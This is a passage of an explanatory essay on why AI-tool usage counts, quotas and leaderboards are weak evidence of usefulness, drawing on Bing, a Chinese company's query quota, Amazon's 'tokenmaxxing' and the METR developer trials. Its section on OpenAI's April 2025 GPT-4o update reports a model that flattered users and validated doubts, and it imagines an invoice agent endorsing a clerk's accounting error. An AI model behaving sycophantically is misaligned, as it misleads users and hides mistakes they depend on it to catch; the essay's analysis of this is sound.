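A search engine is closer to a workplace tool than a social feed is, because people usually come to it with a task. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Bing's managers were trying to increase its share of searches and its revenue from them, so the bug counted as a large improvement by these measures.

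The explanation doesn't involve impulse or social pressure. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked better beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues split the total number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users × visits per user × searches per visit

A good search engine should increase the number of visits, since satisfied people come back, but it should usually reduce the number of searches per visit, since people should find things quickly. The total number of searches combines these two figures, which should move in opposite directions. Searches per visit also fall when people give up, so Kohavi and colleagues want to minimise them only when users complete their task.

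People may also leave because they already have what they need. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li et al., 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for a search in which the results page itself gives people what they need, so they don't click or search again. In a simple log, someone who looks up the weather and closes the page looks the same as someone who gave up.

This has become more important as search engines answer questions directly. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) reports human judgements of 6,904 searches on a system that generates answers. Of the 1,895 searches that users abandoned, 53.2 percent were successful, while 6.5 percent of the 5,009 searches with a click were unsuccessful.

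Abandonment was useful evidence of failure in this sample. Users abandoned 73 percent of the unsuccessful searches and 18 percent of the successful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.1. Knowing that a search was abandoned raised the probability that it had failed from 18 percent to 47 percent, but someone who treated every abandoned search as a failure would still be wrong more often than right. The sample deliberately includes extra difficult sessions, so the figures for ordinary searches could be quite different.

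### When users' approval made an assistant worse

Ratings can cause a similar failure in chatbots. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of helping them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

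OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's responses and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users often press thumbs-down because something has gone wrong, but they can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

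Tests before release mostly failed to catch the problem. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Four days after the release began, OpenAI started restoring the earlier version.

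In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may enjoy reading flattering answers even if relying on them for months leaves that person worse off. The case is not a clean test of this explanation, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI called its view of their effects an early assessment.

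The ratings were also a form of voice, which in Hirschman's account should reveal more than exit does. But asking people to rate each answer didn't solve the problem, because their approval had the same fault as engagement. However, OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other information, in the two days after the release, when it realised its mistake. The case against quick ratings of single answers is therefore stronger than the case against feedback in general.

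### Whether this applies to an agent at work

Allcott and colleagues studied apps that participants found especially tempting, and estimated that 31 percent of use came from poor self-control. Matching invoices isn't tempting in that way, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to Ruth's use of the invoice agent. Her *p* in the Kleinberg model is probably close to zero. It might rise somewhat if the agent ended every answer by offering to do one more thing, but most clerks have other work waiting.

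Results are also easier to check at work, at least when the worker learns about them. Someone who scrolls for an hour may have no clear standard for judging whether the hour went well, but a worker can check whether an invoice was paid.

Ruth gives up her own time when she watches videos on the bus, but when the agent wastes an hour of her paid working day, the company loses most of the value. Her *W* may be low if the alternative is another dull task, so she has less reason to resent a slow agent or to stop using it. A padded agent could therefore suit a clerk reasonably well and still be a bad purchase for the company.

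The Bing problem applies most directly, because it requires only that people try again when something fails. Suppose a clerk gives the agent 100 invoices a week and needs two prompts for each. After an update makes the agent worse, she does 20 invoices by hand and needs four prompts for each of the other 80. Her weekly prompts rise from 200 to 320. A dashboard that counts actions per user would show a 60 percent increase, even though the agent now handles 20 percent fewer invoices. A vendor that used activity to choose between versions of the agent would keep the bad update. A clerk with a usage target could also produce the same increase on purpose.

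Good abandonment also applies to workplace agents, since the best tool for a worker with a finite amount of work may be one that they use briefly. Tomasz might have used the agent three times to clean up a badly organised list of suppliers and then had no more need for it. An agent that sets up a rule to handle recurring invoices could also reduce its own use, because clerks would no longer have to ask it to process them.

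Flattery is a danger wherever workers ask for an opinion. If Ruth has been recording freight in the wrong account and asks whether it belongs there, a sycophantic agent will say yes. She may well give the answer a thumbs-up and continue making the mistake. This is probably a greater risk for someone who writes strategy papers than for someone who writes code, because a programmer can see that the agent was wrong when the code doesn't run.

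### Keeping up with colleagues

Workers can face the same kind of pressure that keeps students on TikTok. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student workers at a US university about their use of language models. All but one used the models, including people who distrusted them and thought the models were harming their writing, thinking or skills. They could refuse in principle, but that meant falling behind colleagues who didn't.

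Viana and colleagues describe a cycle that keeps people using a tool they consider flawed. A failure, such as an invented reference, makes someone aware of a risk. They then check more carefully or limit what they use the tool for. Eventually they find a reason to accept the remaining risk, such as the time saved or everyone else doing it, until another failure restarts the cycle. A usage log would show steady use throughout but would not show the checking.

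These interviews explain how people can keep using something they distrust, but don't show how common this is. The researchers chose participants from people who had answered a survey about AI tools, so the fact that 35 of the 36 were users doesn't give an estimate of adoption among students. Graduate students also compete for jobs and publications more openly than most accounts clerks do with each other. Finally, someone can feel pushed into using a tool and still be glad it exists. Unlike Bursztyn and colleagues, Viana and colleagues didn't ask whether people would prefer the product gone for everyone.

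Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers were more likely to try a coding agent when many of their peers used it. Peer pressure could also help explain this, since some engineers may have worried about looking slow. If one engineer merges a quarter more code, the rest may have to do the same to look as productive as before. Each engineer would then have a good reason to use the agent, even if all of them preferred the old pace.

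This pressure may get the employer more work, but it could also harm the employer. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) presents a model in which people gain by delegating to AI and by using the same tools as others. Output quality may rise at first, but it falls once adoption passes a certain level, because errors spread and people become less able to check them. Individuals still have reason to delegate, so use stays high while the results get worse for everyone. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows why widespread use wouldn't be reassuring by itself.

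### What retention and surveys can correct

Someone who works on recommender systems could object that the industry has known about this for years and has better measures than clicks. Kohavi and colleagues recommended measuring visits per user because people who get bad search results will search more at first but prefer a competitor over time. Milli and colleagues mention newer methods that use return visits to estimate whether a recommendation had lasting value. On this view, the problem comes from measuring short-term activity, and a company that tracks whether people come back will avoid most of it.

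Retention corrects for some failures. The clerk who needs four prompts per invoice may give up after a month, and the increase in activity would then disappear. But in the Kleinberg model, as the table shows, the user keeps coming back as welfare falls from 10 to 1, and leaves only when a visit would be worse than no visit. Retention can therefore show that an agent is worse than the alternative, but it may stay the same while the agent loses nine-tenths of its value.

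Retention is a less useful measure at work than on the web. A dissatisfied Bing user could switch to another search engine in seconds, but most clerks have no second agent. Habit may also keep some people using the agent after it has stopped being worthwhile. And retention can't show pressure from colleagues, because a worker who wants to keep up has a reason to keep using the agent for as long as the others do.

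Surveys can measure things that behaviour doesn't reveal, but they have their own faults. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from people's political opponents and less criticism of their own side. Workers asked to rate an agent's answers might similarly prefer ones that don't challenge them.

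The timing and wording of the question therefore matter. Ruth can say at once whether the agent was pleasant to use, but she can judge its freight postings only after somebody has reconciled the accounts. The finance director could wait until then to ask her about a particular batch. The director could also compare clerks' average answers before and after each update instead of assuming that the heaviest users are the happiest. To find out about pressure, the director would have to ask separately whether Ruth would give up the agent if her colleagues kept it and whether she would prefer that nobody in the department had it. She could sincerely answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

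## Whether workers are free to choose: mandates, targets and leaderboards

The argument from use assumes that Ruth could drop the invoice agent if it stopped being worth her trouble. Many employers now make that harder. Some set a *usage target*, a required or rewarded amount of tool use, and others rank staff by how much AI they use. In July 2025 the head of Ring, Amazon's security-camera business, told staff that they would have to describe how they used AI in their jobs when applying for promotion, according to Fortune (2025).

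Suppose the finance director tells each clerk to put 50 invoices a week through the agent, and they all do. The agent may have saved each of them a morning's work, or they may have fed it invoices they had already posted by hand. The director would need to know how much the clerks would use the agent if they didn't have to. A company in China lowered its target partway through the year in some branches but not others, and the results give a partial answer.

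### A quota of 200 queries a month

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, obtained the text and time of every query that staff at a large medical-device company sent to its internal AI assistant. The assistant was a chat tool rather than an agent, and it answered questions using the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of searching by hand for 40 to 60 minutes. But only 14.8 percent of employees tried it in the first month, March 2025.

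On 31 March the company ordered its roughly 5,000 non-production employees to each submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short got a formal warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay, if they fell short again. The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46 percent by the end of April and 59.1 percent by the end of June.

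More than two-fifths of the workforce gained some experience of the assistant, which was a benefit. The mandate began everywhere at once, so Gong and colleagues had no comparison group and don't claim to know how much of the rise it caused. Still, 31 percent of employees first used the assistant in April, which would be hard to explain without the mandate.

Employees' actual use of the assistant is less encouraging. Among the monthly totals for active users, 12 percent were exactly 200 queries and 95 percent were no more than 220, though the latter figure includes people who fell well short of the target. Use also rose toward the end of the month. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries, compared with 7 or 8 percent for each of the last few workdays.

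Economists call a cluster like this *bunching*. If people used the assistant only when they needed it, some would use it 170 times a month and others 230, and there would be no reason for so many to use it exactly 200 times. A spike at the threshold is therefore good evidence that people were responding to the target. It is weaker evidence that their queries were worthless, since an employee with 150 real questions might add 50 pointless ones to avoid a warning.

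To find out how many queries were padding, Gong and colleagues counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one that the same employee had sent that month, or if a language model judged it personal or off-task. One employee, for example, asked whether cooking fish in an air fryer would destroy the omega-3. The model's labels agreed closely with those of three people who labelled 1,000 queries by hand. Under the 200-query target, 31 percent of queries were low quality.

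The true share of padding seems more likely to be above 31 percent than below it. An employee who needs 50 more queries by Friday can easily ask 50 different questions about medical devices and ignore the answers. The study would count all of those as work-related, because the researchers could see what people asked but not whether they used the replies. The figure could still be too high, since some people repeat a question to get a better answer, but repetition was concentrated near the deadline, which suggests that this wasn't the main reason.

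### What disappeared when the company halved the quota

After three months, branches reported that employees found the quota time-consuming and hard to meet. Headquarters cut it to 100 in July without looking at the queries. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, so some branches treated the new figure as binding and others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 adopted the lower quota in July, eight more did so over the following months, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December.

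This muddle allowed Gong and colleagues to compare employees who had the lower target with employees who, in the same month, still had the higher one. Their model is

queries = employee's usual level + company-wide level that month + β × lower target + everything else

where "lower target" is 1 if the employee's branch had switched by that month and 0 otherwise. The employee's usual level accounts for lasting differences between people, and the monthly level accounts for holidays or growing interest in AI across the company. What remains, β, is the estimated effect of halving the quota.

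The estimate is sound only if the branches would have followed similar trends had none of them switched. This might not hold if, say, well-run branches acted on the memo sooner and were also improving faster. Gong and colleagues found no sign of this. Neither a branch's size nor its earlier use of the assistant predicted when it would switch, and trends were similar before the change. They also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, and the resulting estimates centred on zero. Employees in branches that hadn't switched kept bunching at 200, so news of the lower target apparently didn't change what they thought was required.

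Halving the quota had these effects on the average number of queries per employee per month:

| Employees | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Work-related and not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 |
| Had submitted 180 to 220 queries in some month under the old quota | −59.3 | −39.3 | −20.0 |
| Had not | +1.4 | −12.9 | +14.3 |
| Had tried the assistant before the mandate | −53.3 | −38.0 | −15.3 |
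| Had not | −23.3 | −23.5 | +0.2 |

Total use fell by 30 percent of its average level, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the decline. A manager who saw only the total would have concluded that the assistant was becoming less popular. The small drop in work-related queries could easily be chance, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 14 queries a month to a gain of 7.

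The second row is harder to interpret than the main result, because a third of the queries that disappeared among people who had been hitting the old, higher quota looked like work. Either that quota had been producing some useful queries, or these employees had been making their padding look like work. The study's data are consistent with both explanations.

Workers who had tried the assistant before it was required also cut back sharply. Much of their heavy use was apparently a response to the quota, so voluntary first use doesn't guarantee that later use is voluntary.

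### Whether the lower quota raised sales

The researchers could observe individual output only for a group of more than 500 sales staff, and in that group, less use of the assistant was associated with better results. Monthly sales rose by about 7 percent after a branch switched to the lower target. If heavier use always meant more benefit, sales should have fallen.

These staff worked in only eight branches, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. A method designed for small numbers of branches gave a 95 percent interval from roughly 1 to 15 percent. Leaving out any one branch changed the result little, so no single branch explains it. The result may not apply to engineers or administrators, whose output the study didn't measure.

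The size of the gain is also surprising. Sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month. Even if each query took two minutes, which seems generous for copying and pasting an old question, they would have saved an hour a month, or less than 1 percent of their working time. Gong and colleagues also report that each additional low-quality query in a month was associated with 0.025 percent lower sales. At that rate, the fall in low-quality queries accounts for a gain of about 0.7 percent, a tenth of the total.

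Perhaps the rush to meet the quota came just when sales staff needed to close their own deals, or the lower target improved their work in some way that query counts don't measure. Gong and colleagues say they can't separate the possible mechanisms. The finding that sales didn't suffer is more certain than the 7 percent figure.

The study estimates what happened when a company relaxed a mandate but never dropped it entirely, so it doesn't show that companies should never require people to use AI. The number of first-time users even rose briefly when branches moved to the lower target. A manager who wanted people to try a tool could reasonably copy the mandate, but the query count wouldn't prove that they liked it.

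### Amazon's leaderboard

At the medical-device company, employees had to type or paste each pointless query themselves. An agent makes padding usage much easier, because one instruction can keep it running for hours.

In November 2025, two senior vice presidents at Amazon told staff that the company was making Kiro, its own coding tool, the recommended one, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon said that about 70 percent of its software engineers used Kiro at least once in January. In an internal forum, about 1,500 employees had endorsed the formal adoption of Claude Code, according to a Business Insider report summarized by Slashdot. Amazon hadn't banned Claude Code, but it set stricter requirements for using it in production work.

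The forum thread shows why the 70 percent figure can't be read as a preference for Kiro over its rivals, though it doesn't show what most engineers wanted. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon later made Claude Code available to staff and said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would follow. If an engineer keeps using Kiro after that change, that is better evidence that it suits them.

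Amazon also wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* summarises what employees told the Financial Times in May. Some were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that sort email or deploy code, just to raise their token counts. This was known as "tokenmaxxing". The company said the counts didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said, "Managers are looking at it."

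*‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon shut down KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored people on their Kiro activity, on 29 May. It also reports that the company told Fortune that employees had built the leaderboard, that it was only in beta and that only some staff used it. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell acknowledged that the ranking had raised costs and told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that the company had also adopted a measure, "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code.

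The internal announcement explained the closure more favorably, saying the project had achieved its aim of making people aware of AI. Some employees doubted this. One told reporters they had inflated their ranking after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Amazon replied that it doesn't require teams to use AI or treat usage as a performance metric.

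Both accounts could be true, since a manager can mention a low count in a review even if the company has no policy of scoring it. Workers' beliefs matter more than the official rule for interpreting the log, because an engineer who thinks the count affects their career will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, so they show that padding happened but not how common it was. Padding is also harder to measure under leaderboards than under quotas. People with a quota of 200 can stop at 200, which produces a visible spike at that number in the usage counts, but someone competing for first place has no set point at which to stop. The padding would appear as very heavy use by a few people, and so would the work of an engineer who had found an extremely useful task for agents.

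An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", to rank about 85,000 workers. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker, and was gone by the end of April. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended the thinking behind such figures. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), he describes an engineer who spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive. That engineer's output may well justify the bill, but the example doesn't show that other people near the top of the ranking were equally productive.

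### Flawed metrics that still correlate with output

In an October 2026 memo to software engineers and their managers, Amazon's senior engineers called token counts and adoption figures "deeply flawed" because these measures are disconnected from what matters, and warned that using them as targets could raise costs. They also wrote that the measures had correlated well with the outputs Amazon cares about, and said they expected the correlation to continue for some time. Terkowitz (2026) published the memo with an introduction in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*.

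A measure can be informative about teams on average and still be a poor guide to any one engineer. If the teams that ship the most also use the most AI, a few people running pointless agents won't necessarily hide the pattern. But the memo gives no figures for the correlation, and there are other explanations for it besides AI making teams productive. Teams with more to build may use more of every tool. And if "output" means code changes, which the memo itself lists among the flawed metrics, agents can inflate both AI use and output.

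Managers are to look at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to find out why people there aren't using AI effectively, and at the 90th to see whether delivery has risen in line with usage. This is a sensible use of a weak measure, because it treats the count as a reason to investigate. The check on heavy users is especially important. In a simulation, *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) told some AI agents to use as many tokens as possible and others to get correct results at the lowest cost. The second group cost much less and did slightly better on verified tasks. The agents were following instructions, so the simulation doesn't show how employees behave, but it does show that using more tokens doesn't necessarily produce better results.

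The check on light users could go wrong even if managers carry it out kindly. Some workers will always be in the bottom tenth, and if that means a conversation with the boss, people will try to stay out of the bottom tenth. The easiest way to do that is to run an agent on any task, whether or not it helps.

In the memo, Amazon tries to make that conversation safer. It tells engineers that if their work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing", and asks them to write down why and bring it to their manager (quoted in Osmonbekov (2026), *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing and tells engineers to use their judgment*). In Hirschman's terms, Amazon's log records only exit, and the company is asking engineers to add voice.

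It is unclear how many engineers will take up the offer. The same memo says it is appropriate for them to consider usage metrics when they think about their careers, and that people who aren't adopting AI or raising their output are falling behind. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, notes that the memo doesn't say whether formal reviews or promotion decisions use the metrics. An engineer who finds the tools useless has to trust that a frank report will do less harm than a low usage figure. Some will, especially senior engineers, but a cautious engineer would probably keep the figure up and say nothing.

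One argument for usage targets is that people often need an incentive to try something new. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, thought this was true of most people, though the behaviour at Amazon worried him. The first trials at the medical-device company support his view about incentives.

### Electronic health records

American medicine shows how far adoption and satisfaction can diverge when money drives adoption. Under a 2009 law, the US government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic health records, and later reduced Medicare payments to those that hadn't. Nearly all hospitals and most doctors' offices now have them, a level of success that few workplace technologies have matched if success is measured by usage.

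Physicians rate these records poorly. In *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, Melnick and colleagues (2020) reported an average usability score of 46.1 out of 100, on a scale where products average about 68. Physicians who rated their system more usable also reported a lighter workload. A companion article, *Association of Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability With Patient Interactions*, draws on a survey of 870 US physicians in 2017 and 2018 and describes the records' usability as unacceptable to most physicians.

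Newer surveys suggest that the problem has persisted and that it varies between system functions. For *Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians*, Holmgren, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,067 US family physicians and found that ratings differed widely between functions and were lowest for alerts. In *EMR usability and patient safety*, a national survey of 1,933 physicians, ratings averaged 52 percent of the maximum, and half the respondents considered their system inefficient.

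That survey also shows that a poor rating may depend only partly on the software. Differences between record systems explained 38 percent of the variation in ratings, while differences between hospitals using the same system explained 51 percent. A hospital that installs a system badly can apparently make it unpleasant to use, even if the same software works tolerably elsewhere. An adoption rate close to 100 percent doesn't show how users rate a system or why.

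The comparison with AI agents has limits. A doctor who finds an electronic record hard to use may still find it useful, for instance for seeing another clinic's test results. The government also had its own aims, such as sharing records between hospitals, which could justify a system that doctors find tiresome. The payments went largely to organisations and practices, so in a big hospital the person who decided to adopt the record usually wasn't the person typing into it.

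That last difference makes the case more relevant to the invoice agent, because Ruth didn't buy the agent either. If the vendor gives the finance director a large discount for putting every clerk on the system, full adoption will mostly show that the director accepted the discount.

*Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* (Gomes and Ratwani, 2019) explains that regulators required vendors seeking certification for electronic health records to test usability with formal methods and report the results, including users' satisfaction. Testing evidently didn't make the records pleasant to use, but it gave regulators evidence about usability and satisfaction that the adoption rate couldn't provide.

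### What use under pressure can still show

Pressure makes both use and refusal less informative, but it affects refusal much less. In the earlier invented example, 5 percent of clerks under orders would refuse a useful agent and 10 percent would refuse a useless one. A refusal is therefore twice as likely if the agent is useless, and would move a manager from even odds to a 67 percent probability that it is. Among clerks who were free to stop, stopping was about 2.7 times as likely if the agent was useless.

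But a refusal can show how well an agent works only if the worker has tried it. At the medical-device company, about 41 percent of employees had never sent a query by the end of June, despite the threat of a 200-yuan fine. They may have objected to AI or doubted that anyone would collect the fine, but their avoidance doesn't show how well the assistant worked.

Use beyond the target is also informative, because the target doesn't explain it. Under the 200-query quota, only 5 percent of active users' monthly totals were above 220. After the company cut the quota, 25 percent were above 110. The lower quota let the company see many more people who had some reason of their own to continue. If the finance director asks for 20 invoices a week and Ruth sends 60, the other 40 are fairly good evidence that she finds the agent useful, provided nobody is ranking the clerks.

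The director could then look at which tasks those are. It isn't possible to pick out any single invoice in the log as extra, but clerks who go well past the target will use the agent for different work than clerks who stop at it. Perhaps those who go past it use the agent to match long invoices against several purchase orders, while those who stop at it give the agent one-line bills that take seconds to post by hand. That would suggest that the agent is useful for matching and that clerks give it the simple bills to fill the quota. Timing helps too, since a clerk who uses the agent early in the month probably isn't rushing to meet a month-end deadline.

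The best evidence comes from what people stop doing when the pressure eases. At the medical-device company, the number of queries fell in each of the lower four fifths of the work-relevance scale and rose in the top fifth. Queries with the highest relevance score, which concerned a specific task and a specific product, rose by 11.5 per employee per month. People chose these uses more often when they had a smaller quota to fill. But a quota of 100 remained, and 18 percent of queries were still repeated or off-task, so the company never saw what its employees would do without a quota.

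An employer that tries this should avoid changing anything else at the same time. By June 2026 some companies had gone from encouraging AI use to limiting it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, for example, had begun restricting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot. If the finance director drops the quota and caps the agent's budget in the same month, use could fall because the clerks stopped using the agent for tasks that never needed it, or because the budget ran out for tasks that did.

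## Whether workers can tell when a tool helps them

Suppose the finance director drops every quota and ranking, and Ruth still uses the invoice agent all day. Her choice is now free, but unless she can tell whether the agent helps her, it isn't evidence that it does. She would have to notice both the time it saves and the time she spends fixing its work, then compare her day with one spent working without the agent, which she no longer does. The best-known test of whether people can make this comparison involved programmers.

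### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial mentioned earlier, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and models from early 2025. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

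The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the model

log(time taken) = α + β × AI allowed + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + everything else

where "AI allowed" is 1 or 0, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. The forecast is there to adjust for difficulty, because the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder. Those tasks took 34 percent longer in a simple comparison and 19 percent longer after the adjustment, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

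Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The developers recorded their own times, so they probably had a fair idea of how long they had worked. They more likely misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. A task that needed two hours by hand would have taken about 2 hours 23 minutes with AI. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20 percent would have to think the same task needed almost three hours by hand. Nobody did the same task both ways, so nothing in their work corrected this belief.

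They were also free to ignore the AI on any task. If they had wanted only to finish quickly and had judged the tools correctly, being allowed to use AI could not have slowed them down. The slowdown is therefore direct evidence that people can freely choose a tool that makes them slower.

A retention figure would have hidden this, since 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Some may have sensibly accepted a slower tool because it was less tiring. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort". METR also paid $150 an hour, so a slow tool cost these developers less than it would cost someone paid by the task. Continued use was a poor measure of how fast they worked, though it may have been a fair sign that they liked working with Cursor.

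The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also said that AI helped more on unfamiliar work, and the data moderately supported this, since the slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task. So they seem to have had some sense of where AI was more useful, even though they were wrong about its average effect. In a workplace, the tasks that people choose to give an agent may be better evidence of whether it helps them than how much they use it overall.

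The 19 percent figure is now out of date. It comes from 16 experts working on large, mature projects with tools much weaker than current agents. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying it to other settings or later models.

### Developers who wouldn't give AI up

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part in a study that would require them to do some work without AI.

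For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4 percent cut, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. The people most enthusiastic about AI did not take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

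A trial could understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time needed by 5 percent on eight of them and by 90 percent on the other two. The trial should find an average saving of 22 percent if the developer submits all ten tasks, but only 5 percent if they hold back those two.

This argument holds only if developers can recognise the tasks on which AI helps most. If they were only guessing, leaving out the tasks they picked wouldn't bias the estimate in any particular direction. The first trial gives some reason to think they can, and a gap between 2 hours and 20 hours is much easier to judge than one between 100 minutes and 120. But the case for a larger speedup depends partly on the same judgement that the first trial called into question.

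The data had other problems. Some developers found it hard to report their time because they did unrelated work while an agent ran. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

The refusals are themselves evidence of what developers preferred, because they gave up $50 an hour for work on tasks of their own choosing, whereas a worker gives up nothing by clicking on a company dashboard. In the first trial, developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, yet agreed to go without it on about half of their tasks. If more of them refused a few months later, they probably thought they would lose more by working without AI.

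Part of the change may be due to METR cutting the pay from $150 an hour. Selection had also begun before the second trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The 2025 slowdown may therefore be somewhat overstated too.

A developer's refusal to work without AI also doesn't show whether the reason is speed, comfort or habit. Another developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone used to the Uber may hate the walk even when traffic makes walking faster. The refusals are good evidence that these developers valued working with AI, but they are weaker evidence that it saved them time and can't be used to estimate how much.

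### What later studies add

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. This difference between speed and value could be real. For example, AI might let a researcher build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the time, but the researcher would not have bothered to build it without AI.

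Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the added value. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random.

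The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds, because nobody had to pay and some people named sums larger than METR's estimate of their wage. Employees also have little reason to pay for a tool if most of the extra value goes to their employer.

For similar reasons, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of tool use among Anthropic's staff when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It criticised the survey's size, framing and lack of detail, and cited its own findings on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

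Evidence that doesn't depend on workers' impressions points to large gains in at least one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information about the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, these findings are hard to reconcile with AI slowing down the company's researchers.

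The assessment measures a company's progress, so it doesn't show whether individual researchers can tell how much AI helps them. When METR published its survey in May, it knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared people's own estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. Workers may now be right that agents make them faster, but nobody has established how accurately they estimate the speedup.

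The type of work probably matters as well. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, suggests that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature projects. This could explain why METR found a slowdown while other studies found gains, though none of the reviewed studies was designed to test it.

### How often doctors are right to dismiss a warning

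The developers in the first trial overrated a tool they were using. Workers may also wrongly reject a tool, and measuring how often they do requires someone to examine each case, not just a usage log. Researchers have done this with medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software may warn that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys or that the drug interacts badly with another. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Experts can later read the patient's records and judge whether the override was appropriate. These reviews are among the few direct measures of how often people are right to reject a machine's advice.

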